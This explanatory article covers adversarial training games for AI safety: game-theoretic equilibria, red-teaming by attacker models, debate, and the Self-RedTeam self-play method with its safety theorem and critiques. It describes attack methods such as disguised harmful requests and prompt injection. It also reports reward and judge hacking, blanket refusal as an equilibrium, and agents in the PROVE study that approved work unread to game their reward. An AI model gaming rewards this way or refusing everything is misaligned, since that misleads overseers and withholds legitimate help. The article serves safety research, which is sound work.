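# Adversarial training games and AI safety

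## Players, payoffs and equilibria

In adversarial training games, AI models compete, and the outcome determines the reward each model learns from. For example, one model may write requests meant to draw dangerous instructions out of another. Two models may argue for different answers in front of a judge, or one may try to get a wrong solution past a second model that checks it. These games could help with AI safety because developers can't list in advance all the ways a model might go wrong, and an opponent rewarded for finding failures may find some they would never have tested for. How well this works depends on what each side is rewarded for and where the training settles, if it settles at all. Game theory has terms for both, and a few of them are enough to follow the research.

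### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a language model, the output is a response to a prompt, and the model's policy gives the probability of each possible response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three sources of reward in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. In the standard version, the predicted probability that they prefer a given response is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its score minus the other response's score, so equal scores give a 50% chance and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. With AI feedback, another language model compares the responses, which is much cheaper but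 introduces that model's biases. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. These rewards are less noisy, but they only work where such a check exists, and they leave out qualities like tone and safety.

The score is always a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can earn reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. This can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. Such responses may have been rare or absent in the reward model's training comparisons. Liu and colleagues give repetitive, long-winded and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results. The usual precaution is to penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier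 behaviour. Another is to average several reward models, so that the quirks of any one matter less. Exploiting the errors of a judge who decides a contest between models is called judge hacking.

So far the prompts come from a fixed collection and only one model is learning. Suppose a second model writes the prompts and is rewarded when the first one fails. The first model's score can now fall even if its policy stays the same, because the prompts have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with an example. Someone kicking a rock down a hill needs to know the rock's mass and the slope of the ground, but someone kicking a person down the hill has to consider that the person may see it coming and react. Similarly, which policy is best for the first model now depends on the second model's policy, which is also changing as it learns.

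### The parts of a game

A formal game has players, strategies and payoffs. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a strategy as a complete plan, with a choice for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that never come up. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, averaged if chance is involved. For a model in training, the policy is the strategy and the average reward is the payoff. A judge that applies a fixed standard is part of the rules. Training the judge as well makes it a player and changes the game.

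In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total. For example, when two players compete and exactly one wins, their chances of winning add up to 1. Subtracting half of the total from each payoff makes a constant-sum game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives, so the equilibria stay the same.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Occasionally a player has a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other whatever the opponents do. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding what the object is worth to you is dominant, because a lower bid can lose you the object without reducing the price you would pay, and a higher bid changes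 the outcome only when it makes you overpay. If every player has a dominant strategy, the combination is a dominant-strategy equilibrium. This is about the best result available to a designer who wants honest behaviour, since it doesn't depend on players predicting each other correctly.

An equilibrium can be a bad result for every player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by testifying against the other, whatever the other does. In Turocy and von Stengel's version, both therefore testify and get a payoff of 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had stayed silent.

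Most games have no dominant strategies, so game theorists use the weaker idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Each strategy in the set is a best response to the others.

### A guard and two attacks

In one example game, a defender can guard against one of two attacks, A or B, and an attacker picks one of them. Neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Unguarded, A does 3 units of damage and B does 1; a guarded attack does none. The attacker's payoff is the damage and the defender's is minus the damage, so the game is zero-sum.

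| Damage done | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards B | 3 | 0 |

The obvious thing is to guard A. The attacker's best response to that is B, which does 1 unit of damage. But if the attacker is going to use B, the defender should guard B; if the defender guards B, the attacker should switch to A; and if the attacker uses A, the defender should guard A, which is where we started. In each of the four cells one of the players gains by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium. (Two learners that each respond only to the opponent's latest move can go round this circle for ever, and something like it happens in real training.)

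The way out is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities. Say the defender guards A with probability p. Attack A then does 3(1 − p) units on average, and attack B does p. The attacker will use whichever is larger, so the defender's worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4.

The defender guards A three quarters of the time, and either attack does 0.75 damage on average. Similarly, if the attacker uses A with probability q, the average damage is 1 − q when the defender guards A and 3q when the defender guards B. These are equal at q = 1/4, where the average damage is again 0.75.

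So the defender can hold the average damage to 0.75 whatever the attacker does, and the attacker can guarantee at least that much against any defense. The minimax value of the game is therefore 0.75. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two guarantees are always equal in a finite two-player zero-sum game if the players can randomize their choices.

In equilibrium, the attacker uses A, the more damaging attack, only a quarter of the time because the guard usually covers it. If A did 9 units of damage instead of 3, the guard would cover it nine times in ten, the attacker would use it one time in ten, and the value of the game would rise only from 0.75 to 0.9. How often an attack is used against a well-defended system is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

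Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and finitely many choices has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize among their choices. A language model with a length limit has a finite, though very large, number of possible responses, so the theorem applies in principle to games between such models. It does not guarantee that a given network can represent an equilibrium strategy or that training will find one.

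Nash also noted that in a two-person zero-sum game all equilibria give the players the same payoffs, and that this need not hold in other games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which two players get 10 each if both pick the first option, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they fail to match. Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, and once the players have settled on the worse one, neither gains by switching alone. Outside zero-sum games, then, the fact that two models have reached an equilibrium does not show that the outcome is good.

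### Moving first

In a variant of the guarding game, the defender must commit first to one visible choice. If the defender guards A, the attacker uses B and does 1 unit of damage. If the defender guards B, the attacker uses A and does 3. The defender therefore does best to guard A and lose 1, a third more than in the original game. If the attacker had to show its choice first instead, the defender would guard against it and lose nothing.

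Being predictable hurts the defender more than going first. A defender who openly commits to guarding A three quarters of the time, but keeps the actual draw hidden until the attack, is back at 0.75. When one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it, the outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the Nash, minimax and Stackelberg solutions coincide in finite two-person zero-sum games, as long as the leader can commit to a mix. Their interest in the question came from real security work, such as the ARMOR program at Los Angeles International Airport, which used a Stackelberg model to plan road checkpoints and patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs. The model assumed that an attacker would watch for a while before choosing a target. A released AI model is in much the same position as the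 airport, since people can probe it for as long as they like while it stays the same.

In games that aren't zero-sum, committing first can be an advantage. Turocy and von Stengel describe a software vendor who can inspect a customer for breaches of the licence. Inspections cost the vendor something, and getting caught costs the customer nine times what undetected cheating would bring in. If both choose at the same time, the vendor inspects 10% of the time, the customer cheats 20% of the time, and the vendor's average payoff is −2. If the vendor can announce an inspection rate slightly above 10% and stick to it, the customer's best response is to stop cheating. The vendor then loses only the cost of inspections, which averages a little over 0.1.

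Games with several turns bring in another difficulty, the empty threat. Suppose a company first chooses high or low quality, and a customer sees the choice and then decides whether to buy. In one Nash equilibrium, the customer refuses everything and the company offers low quality. The company gains nothing by offering high quality if the customer would refuse it anyway, and the customer loses nothing by planning to refuse high quality, because the company never offers it. But a customer who was offered high quality would do better to buy it. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out plans like this one by requiring each player to respond optimally even in situations that never arise in play. One finds it by working backwards from the last move. The customer would buy high quality and refuse low, so the company offers high quality, and both get a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

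In debate, if a debater stays honest because its opponent would expose a lie, then in equilibrium the opponent never has to expose one. The debater's honesty still depends on the opponent being able to do so. Training gives a model practice mainly in situations that come up, so the opponent may get little practice at exposing lies.

### From board games to language models

Researchers had success training models against adversaries well before anyone applied the approach to the safety of language models. The clearest cases are programs that learned by self-play, which means playing against themselves, or against copies or earlier versions of themselves. These programs became very strong at Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. The rules of these games also determine who won, so there is no reward model to exploit.

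Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014. One network produces images, a second tries to tell them from real photographs, and the first improves by fooling the second, so its score comes from a network that is also learning. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues used an adversary to make image classifiers more reliable. A search procedure looked for tiny changes to an image that would make the classifier mislabel it, and the classifier trained on the most damaging changes the search found. This is a min-max problem, in which the classifier minimises the loss that the search maximises.

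A year later, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* to use self-play for questions that no set of rules can settle. They compared debate to Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, is good. But if a second copy of the program answers the move and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score. Debate replaces the moves with arguments and, in a much bigger change, replaces the rules with a human judge.

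This history has produced three families of game. In the first, an attacker earns reward for making a model fail and a defender earns reward for resisting. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have a single language model play both roles, while separate models score the results. In the second, debate, two models take turns making statements, and each earns reward for persuading the judge. In the third, a prover offers a solution to a verifier and earns reward if the verifier accepts it, in some versions even when it is wrong. The verifier earns reward for telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge in this game is also a player that learns.

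## Why an adversary can find failures that cooperative training misses

All three kinds of game rely on the idea that an opponent will turn up failures that the developers, or a helpful second model, would miss. As a list of premises, the argument goes:

1. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, so a rare failure has almost no effect on it.
2. Tests on ordinary prompts will usually miss a rare failure too, even one that will happen every day once the model is in wide use.
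3. An opponent that earns reward for failures can find them in far fewer tests.
4. A partner that shares the model's reward may lose by pointing them out.
5. Training on the failures the opponent finds also removes similar ones that it didn't find.

The claims about averages and ordinary tests follow almost entirely from arithmetic, and there is good evidence that directed search works better than random search. It is less clear that cooperation causes flaws to be missed, because a partner with the right reward will report them. Researchers have had the most trouble with the last step, which is making a fix work against attacks that were not used in training.

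### Average loss and worst-case loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, so lowering the loss plays the same part as raising the reward. For an image classifier, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal of ordinary training as

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss on that image, and E means the average over images drawn from the data. In the min-max problem of adversarial training, an opponent alters the image first:

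min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

δ is the alteration, and S is the set of alterations the opponent may use, such as changing each pixel by at most a tiny amount. Nobody can try every alteration, so in practice the maximum is the worst one the attacker manages to find.

This objective still averages over images and takes the worst case only over changes to each one. If the attacker can write the whole prompt, as it often can with a language model, the average drops out:

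min over θ of max over x in X of L(θ, x)

where X is the set of prompts the attacker could write.

Suppose a harmful answer has a loss of 1, an acceptable one has a loss of 0, and the model fails on one prompt in a million. The failure adds 0.000001 to the average loss. Fixing a mistake that happens on one prompt in a thousand would lower the average a thousand times as much. Under the worst-case objective, the loss stays at 1 until the rare failure is gone. Raising the rare failure's loss to a million in ordinary training would help only if the failing prompt appeared in the sample of prompts used to estimate the average.

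The worst-case objective does not reward better answers to ordinary prompts, so a useful model needs other training as well. Even a very low loss guarantees nothing about alterations outside S. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, but their best network for small colour photographs was right only 46% of the time.

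### Searching for a one-in-a-million failure

If each random test fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a developer who runs 10,000 random tests has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million tests. At 100 million queries a day, the same failure happens about 100 times a day.

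Now suppose an attacker can raise the failure rate to one in a thousand by writing prompts closer to the ones that cause failures. Another 10,000 tests would then produce about ten failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000.

This calculation assumes the thousandfold gain, but Uesato, Kumar and colleagues got gains of that order in simulation (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). They trained programs to keep a simulated human body standing. A typical program fell about once in 110,000 trials, so a 95% chance of seeing a fall in random testing would have required more trials than the training did. Their adversary typically needed 33 trials to find a fall. On a simulated driving task, where crashes were more common, it needed 5 trials to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

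To build the adversary, the researchers used records of earlier versions of the same program, which fell more often. They trained a second network on these records to predict how likely a fall was from each starting position. The adversary then drew many starting positions at random and tried the one with the highest predicted risk. This works only if the finished program fails in the same sorts of situations as its earlier versions. The search doesn't require two players with opposed interests, though, and developers could run it on their own model during ordinary testing.

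The cases an attacker finds don't show how often a failure happens in normal use, because the attacker chose the situations. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to failures from starting positions that their search favoured. On the driving task, they could then reliably estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three from 750 trials, while random testing needed 11,000.

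Developers can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure without seeing it happen. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a prompt that a model nearly always refuses may still work once in many tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test prompt would work and extrapolated from the highest probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which isn't true of attackers who change their approach when something fails.

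### What the reviewer earns reward for

Finding a flaw helps only if the finder reports it. Suppose one model produces flawed work, and a second model finds the flaw while reviewing it. If the reviewer reports the flaw, the first model can fix it, but a judge who sees the report will reject the original version.

| How the reviewer earns reward | Payoff if it reports the flaw | Payoff if it says nothing |
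|---|---|---|
| Shares 1 with the author if the judge accepts the original version | 0 | 1 |
| Gets 1 for a flaw that the judge confirms | 1 | 0 |
| Shares 1 with the author if the final version is correct | 1 | 0 |

The usual argument for an adversary is that a reviewer rewarded for finding flaws gains by reporting them, while one that shares the author's reward for acceptance loses. But a shared reward for correctness would also encourage the reviewer to report flaws. The problem arises when nobody can check correctness directly, and the author and reviewer are rewarded for work that looks correct to the judge. The reviewer then gains nothing by reporting a flaw the judge would have missed, and risks a rejection.

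Rewarding reviewers for accurate verdicts doesn't always help either. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of AI agents that each did a task and then reviewed the other's work, for ten rounds. The rules allowed an agent to approve work only after reading its complete log, but the logs were too long to send, so the agents should have rejected everything. However, a verdict earned points if it matched whether the work was correct, and the work was correct 87% of the time. Approving work without reading the log therefore earned points far more often than following the rules. The agents kept notes between rounds and soon worked this out. Both approved without the log in 65% of rounds.

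One remedy is to penalise a reviewer for approving faulty work. If a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty has to be larger than (4p − 2)/(1 − p), where p is the share of work that is correct. This is about 11 when 87% is correct and 196 when 99% is, so keeping reviewers careful gets harder as the authors improve. Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depended on whether the log had arrived, with a penalty for any approval without it. Joint approvals without the log fell to 1% of rounds. This didn't need an adversary, but it did need a program to check whether the log had arrived.

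Cooperative training seems to work best when a critic earns reward for improving an answer. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a critic and the model it advised trained together. Revising with the critic's comments raised scores more than simply trying again, and the advantage grew late in training. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a stricter scheme that rewards the critic only if it names a real weakness, the model acts on the comment, and that aspect of the answer improves.

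But helping and judging are different skills. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, first trained critics on maths problems with rewards based only on the author's answers. With some versions of the reward, the critics were too cautious and let wrong answers stand. Another version gave the most reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, and those critics also led the author to change right answers to wrong ones. The critics did better when Xi and colleagues trained them to tell right answers from wrong ones before adding the reward for improvement. One model gained 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on others. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports a similar result for critics of generated web pages. The safety feedback model in *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) also earns reward both for improving answers and for labelling them correctly.

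A cooperative reviewer can be honest and useful if there is a reliable check on its judgement. But it only comments on the answers it is given, and it has no incentive to search for the rare prompt that causes a failure. A tester that chose the prompts and was rewarded for failures would search for such prompts, but it would effectively be an attacker.

### From finding failures to fixing them

Adversarial training makes a model safer only if the attacker can trigger the failure and the judge can recognise it. The attacker may not be able to trigger a failure that the model conceals. The fix must also carry over to cases the attacker didn't find. Finally, the model must stay useful, since it could otherwise avoid harmful answers by refusing everything.

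*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to meet these conditions with language models, made at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers wanted a system that would avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use while still doing its job well. They used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured.

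The classifier began with 166,210 labelled examples, mostly from fan fiction. Contractors then tried to write passages describing injuries that it would classify as safe. Their handwritten attempts supplied 1,492 training examples, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased such attempts to make another 12,514. A further 4,904 came from contractors using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The team retrained the classifier on each new batch.

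After adversarial training, contractors needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. This is an improvement, but a persistent attacker would still find a failure in under an hour. Some of the improvement may only reflect the classifier learning to recognise the style of these particular attacks. On a fresh set of ordinary snippets, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 that contained injuries. The training did no visible harm there, but misses were already so rare that the test could hardly have shown a benefit.

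Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of this reliability to the classifier's strictness. It blocked any snippet it rated as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, including roughly a quarter of harmless snippets. Raters barely noticed a loss of quality, because the story model could write another sentence, but the team did not know whether this would hold for more open-ended tasks. They also had doubts about their attackers, because the contractors tended to submit borderline injuries while the researchers found more blatant failures with the same tool. An attempt to train a language model as the attacker had failed.

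A defence can also look strong because the test was weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Several of the defences had trained on collections of known attacks, which gave little protection against new ones. Earlier work on image classifiers had similarly found that training gave meaningful robustness only when researchers optimised the attacks against the model during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they included. Nasr and colleagues also warn that automated judges make mistakes that attackers can exploit, and they checked their own successes by hand.

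The main reason for letting the attacker learn alongside the defender is to keep the attacker finding new exploits. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) argues that an attacker facing a fixed model keeps finding the same few. If the defender learns to resist an exploit soon after the attacker finds it, the exploit stops earning reward and the attacker has to look for another.

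OpenAI has since done this on a very large scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker against a varied group of defenders. The training used about as much computing power as the company's recent production models used for reinforcement learning, and the paper describes it as the largest published safety training run of its kind. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page, email or other material the defender reads while doing a job. The defender earned reward for finishing the job as well as for resisting the attack, so it couldn't win by refusing to work.

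Wallace and colleagues then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. The model resisted every attack in a set that people had written for an earlier competition. In tests using strong attacks and unfamiliar scenarios that the team had kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

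## One model trained as both attacker and defender

Training one model as both attacker and defender keeps both roles learning and takes about half the memory of training two separate models. In Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets*, the same network writes an attack under one set of instructions and answers it under another. Liu and colleagues also wanted the model to find its own weaknesses instead of adapting to the attacks that a separate attacker tends to use. They prove that the defender gives only safe replies if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, though this guarantee depends a good deal on how the game is scored.

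### One round of the game

1. The attacker receives a seed prompt. Half of the 26,000 seeds ask for something harmful, such as a program that deletes government files. The other half only resemble harmful requests, such as one for a program that reads public government files.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed. A harmful request should stay harmful but become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should stay harmless but look suspicious.
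3. The defender receives the rewritten prompt, without the seed, and replies.
4. A separate model called WildGuard acts as the judge. It labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, the reply as harmful or harmless, and the reply as a refusal or an answer.
5. These labels set both rewards, and the training algorithm updates the weights that the two roles share.

Both roles write out their reasoning before they answer. Neither the opponent nor the judge sees this reasoning, so the attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it. Half of the seeds go through the attacker, and the defender gets the rest unchanged, so it also practices on plain requests.

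The defender gains an amount h if its reply is harmless and loses h if it is harmful. It also gains an amount f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite. (Liu and colleagues give both amounts only as symbols.)

| Prompt after rewriting | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | h − f |
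| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −h + f |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker does better when it gets the defender to give a harmful answer or refuse a harmless prompt.

The harmless prompts are there to stop the defender from refusing everything. If every prompt were harmful, a defender that always refused would earn the top score, h + f, each time. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, an always-refusing defender averages only h, while one that tells them apart still averages h + f. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also have one model play both roles, but they train it only on harmful requests and give the defender full marks for refusing, so nothing in that game discourages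 blanket refusal.

Self-RedTeam also uses two rewards that are not zero-sum. Both roles earn one for giving their reasoning and answer in the right format. The attacker earns the other if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed. Without this second reward, the attacker could turn harmless seeds into harmful prompts, and the defender would get less practice at answering harmless ones.

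The update is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it compares attacks only with other attacks and replies only with other replies. The algorithm first subtracts the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. It then subtracts the average score for the output's role and divides by that role's standard deviation. Outputs that score above their role's average become more likely. If both roles shared one average and the defender won most rounds, nearly every reply would score above it and nearly every attack below it, including attacks that almost worked. Liu and colleagues found the separate averages critical. A run of 200 updates takes two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors.

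### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about a simpler game. The reward r lies between −1 and 1. A harmful reply scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores exactly 0 whatever the prompt. The defender tries to maximize the average of r, and the attacker tries to minimize it. If their policies form a Nash equilibrium, then the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0, so it is safe.

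The proof has three steps:

1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which earns 0 against any attacker. In equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so its average reward is already at least 0.
2. Suppose that some prompt gave the defender less than 0. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and push the average below 0. But in equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching either, so there is no such prompt.
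3. The only score below 0 is the −1 for a harmful reply. The reply to every prompt is therefore safe.

The second step also applies to prompts that the attacker never sends in equilibrium, because it assumes only that the attacker could send them. No amount of testing on a list of known attacks could establish the result for those prompts.

### What the theorem guarantees

"Safe" here means the judge scores the reply as safe. If WildGuard misclassifies a dangerous reply as harmless, the defender can keep giving that reply in equilibrium.

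The proof also has a gap when replies are random. Liu and colleagues treat the reply to each prompt as fixed, but a language model's replies are normally random, as their own model's are during training. With random replies, the second step shows only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender can reach that average by giving a helpful answer worth +1 half of the time and a harmful one worth −1 the other half.

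This can happen in an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker always asks for bomb-making instructions and the defender always refuses, for a score of 0. If asked how to store cleaning products, the defender would give good advice half of the time and dangerous advice the other half. The attacker gains nothing by switching to the cleaning question, which also averages a score of 0, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answer to a question that never comes up.

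More generally, if the best safe reply to a prompt scores s, up to s/(1 + s) of the replies can be harmful. That is half when s is 1, a fifth when s is 0.25, and none when s is 0. So the theorem holds in full where no reply scores better than a refusal, as one would expect for the most dangerous requests. It can fail for prompts that have both a useful answer and a harmful one.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap by using subgame perfect equilibrium, which also covers prompts that never come up, like the cleaning question. Any reply the defender might give has to score at least as well as a refusal, so none can be harmful.

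Liu and colleagues discuss the extra rewards in an appendix, but not the problem of random replies. They suggest treating the extra rewards as rules that limit which policies each player may use, so the defender must follow the format and must not refuse harmless prompts. They say the theorem then applies unchanged, but the first step of the proof has the defender switch to refusing everything, which the rules now forbid. One could repair the proof by having the defender switch instead to a policy that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely. This assumes that such a policy is available to the defender. A real network may not be able to learn it, although any network can learn to refuse everything.

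According to the appendix, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. Jaques, a co-author, said in a talk that the game at least points in the right direction for a provably safe model.

### How the trained models did

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three were sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, one was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one was a copy of that Llama model with its refusals removed. They used 14 tests: nine fixed sets of harmful prompts, two of harmless ones, and three automated methods that adapt their attacks to the model. The hardest fixed set came from WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and disguised requests. The seeds were plain requests from the same collection.

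| Model | Disguised harmful prompts that worked, before and after training | Disguised harmless prompts answered, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 87%, 54% | 99%, 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86%, 49% | 99%, 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74%, 37% | 99%, 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68%, 21% | 98%, 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99%, 24% | 99%, 81% |

These are large improvements with only a small increase in refusals, except for the last model, which hardly ever refused anything to begin with. They still fall some way short of the "up to 95%" reduction in harmful outputs that the paper and the talk both report. That figure matches a much easier test, in which Llama's failures on undisguised requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

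The adaptive attacks give a better idea of how far the models are from the theorem's ideal. In PAIR, another language model keeps refining a single prompt until it works. Its success rate against the 14B model fell from 22% to 11%, and against the 7B model from 31% to 19%. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 66% of requests against the 14B model and 80% against the 7B model, down from 76% and 88%. The theorem covers only single prompts, so X-Teaming's success doesn't contradict it. But PAIR's prompts are moves the attacker could have made in the game. By the end of training the defender was giving harmless replies almost every time to its own attacker, so PAIR was finding weaknesses that this attacker had missed. (A different judge scored the PAIR attacks, which may account for some of the difference.)

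Liu and colleagues also trained models only as defenders, to test whether an attacker that changes during training helped. In the main comparison, both kinds of training included extra practice on the model's own earlier answers to harmless prompts, which preserves its conversational quality. For the 14B model, 37% of the disguised WildJailbreak prompts worked after self-play, compared with 51% after defender-only training. Self-play helped the 7B model and Llama less on that test, and on HarmBench, another set of attacks, it left them very slightly worse than defender-only training did.

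It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from having an opponent that learns. The defender-only runs appear to have used the seed prompts without rewriting them. If so, those defenders never saw a disguised request in training, and a fixed collection of disguised prompts might have helped them too. The extra practice on harmless prompts kept the 14B model helpful but made it more vulnerable to disguised requests. Without the practice, only 27% of the disguised prompts worked, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general helpfulness was 21%. With it, the win rate was 38%, about the same as before training.

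The evidence that self-play makes the attacks more varied is stronger. Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a defender that never changed, and had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks of each kind into 35 tactics. The attacker with the fixed opponent placed the request in a detailed story or context in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker's most common tactic accounted for 30%. The spread of tactics was equivalent to using 4.6 tactics equally often for the self-play attacker, and 1.9 for the other. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning.

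Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacks are new because the original model predicts them poorly. Their perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, was 24.74, compared with 8.62 for another set of attacks. According to the main text, that other set came from the attacker with the fixed opponent, but according to the appendix, it came from the original model itself. A model naturally predicts its own writing more easily, so this is weak evidence of novelty.

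### Refusing everything as an equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different defenders can satisfy the theorem. The paper's example uses malicious prompts, meaning prompts to which no reply scores above 0. If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, refusing everything is a best response for the defender. The attacker can't do any better by changing its prompts, because this defender scores 0 on all of them. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender is useless because it also refuses harmless prompts.

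The game also has an equilibrium with a perfect defender, which refuses malicious prompts and gives the best possible answer to all others. The attacker still sends only malicious prompts, because any other prompt would give the defender a positive score. Both defenders therefore refuse every prompt they receive and average 0, so we can't tell from the rewards which one the training has produced.

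The argument relies on a refusal scoring 0 on every prompt, which is true in the theorem's game but not in the one Liu and colleagues used for training. In their game, a refusal scores h + f on a harmful prompt and h − f on a harmless one, so an attacker facing a defender that always refuses would do best to send harmless prompts. The defender would then gain by answering them.

The rewards in the table allow a stronger theorem than the published one. On every prompt, the defender's highest possible score is h + f. Suppose that the players can use any policy and optimize only the zero-sum part of their rewards. The defender can guarantee h + f by handling every prompt correctly, so it must average at least that much in equilibrium. This holds for each prompt, because the attacker would switch to any prompt where the defender averaged less. Since no reply can score above h + f, every reply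 must earn exactly that. By the judge's classifications, the defender therefore refuses all harmful prompts and gives harmless answers to all the others, even when its replies are random.

But this result is again about equilibrium, and training can stop somewhere much worse. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without the hidden reasoning, it answered only 53% of the disguised harmless prompts, despite the penalty for refusing them. It answered 85% when trained with the reasoning, and 94% when the extra practice on harmless prompts was added as well.

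### How the two roles interfere

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection is to the shared weights. Write x for the attacker's prompt, y for the defender's reply, and π for the probabilities that the model gives them. J_D is the defender's average reward and J_A the attacker's. A gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest. La Malfa and colleagues add the two roles' gradients together:

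∇J_D + ∇J_A = E[ r(x, y) · ( ∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(x) ) ]

The first term inside the brackets is the direction that makes the reply more likely, and the second is the direction that makes the attack more likely. When the defender resists an attack and r is positive, the update makes the reply more likely and the attack less likely. When an attack succeeds and r is negative, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. (The formula gives each role credit only for its own text. The full gradients would cancel exactly, because one player's average reward is minus the other's.)

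Each of these changes is what its role needs. The difficulty is that both of them alter the same weights, so a step that improves the defender's replies can also change how the model writes attacks. Let g_D be the defender's part of the update and g_A the attacker's. After a small defender step of size η, the attacker's average reward changes by about

η ( g_A · g_D − |g_D|² )

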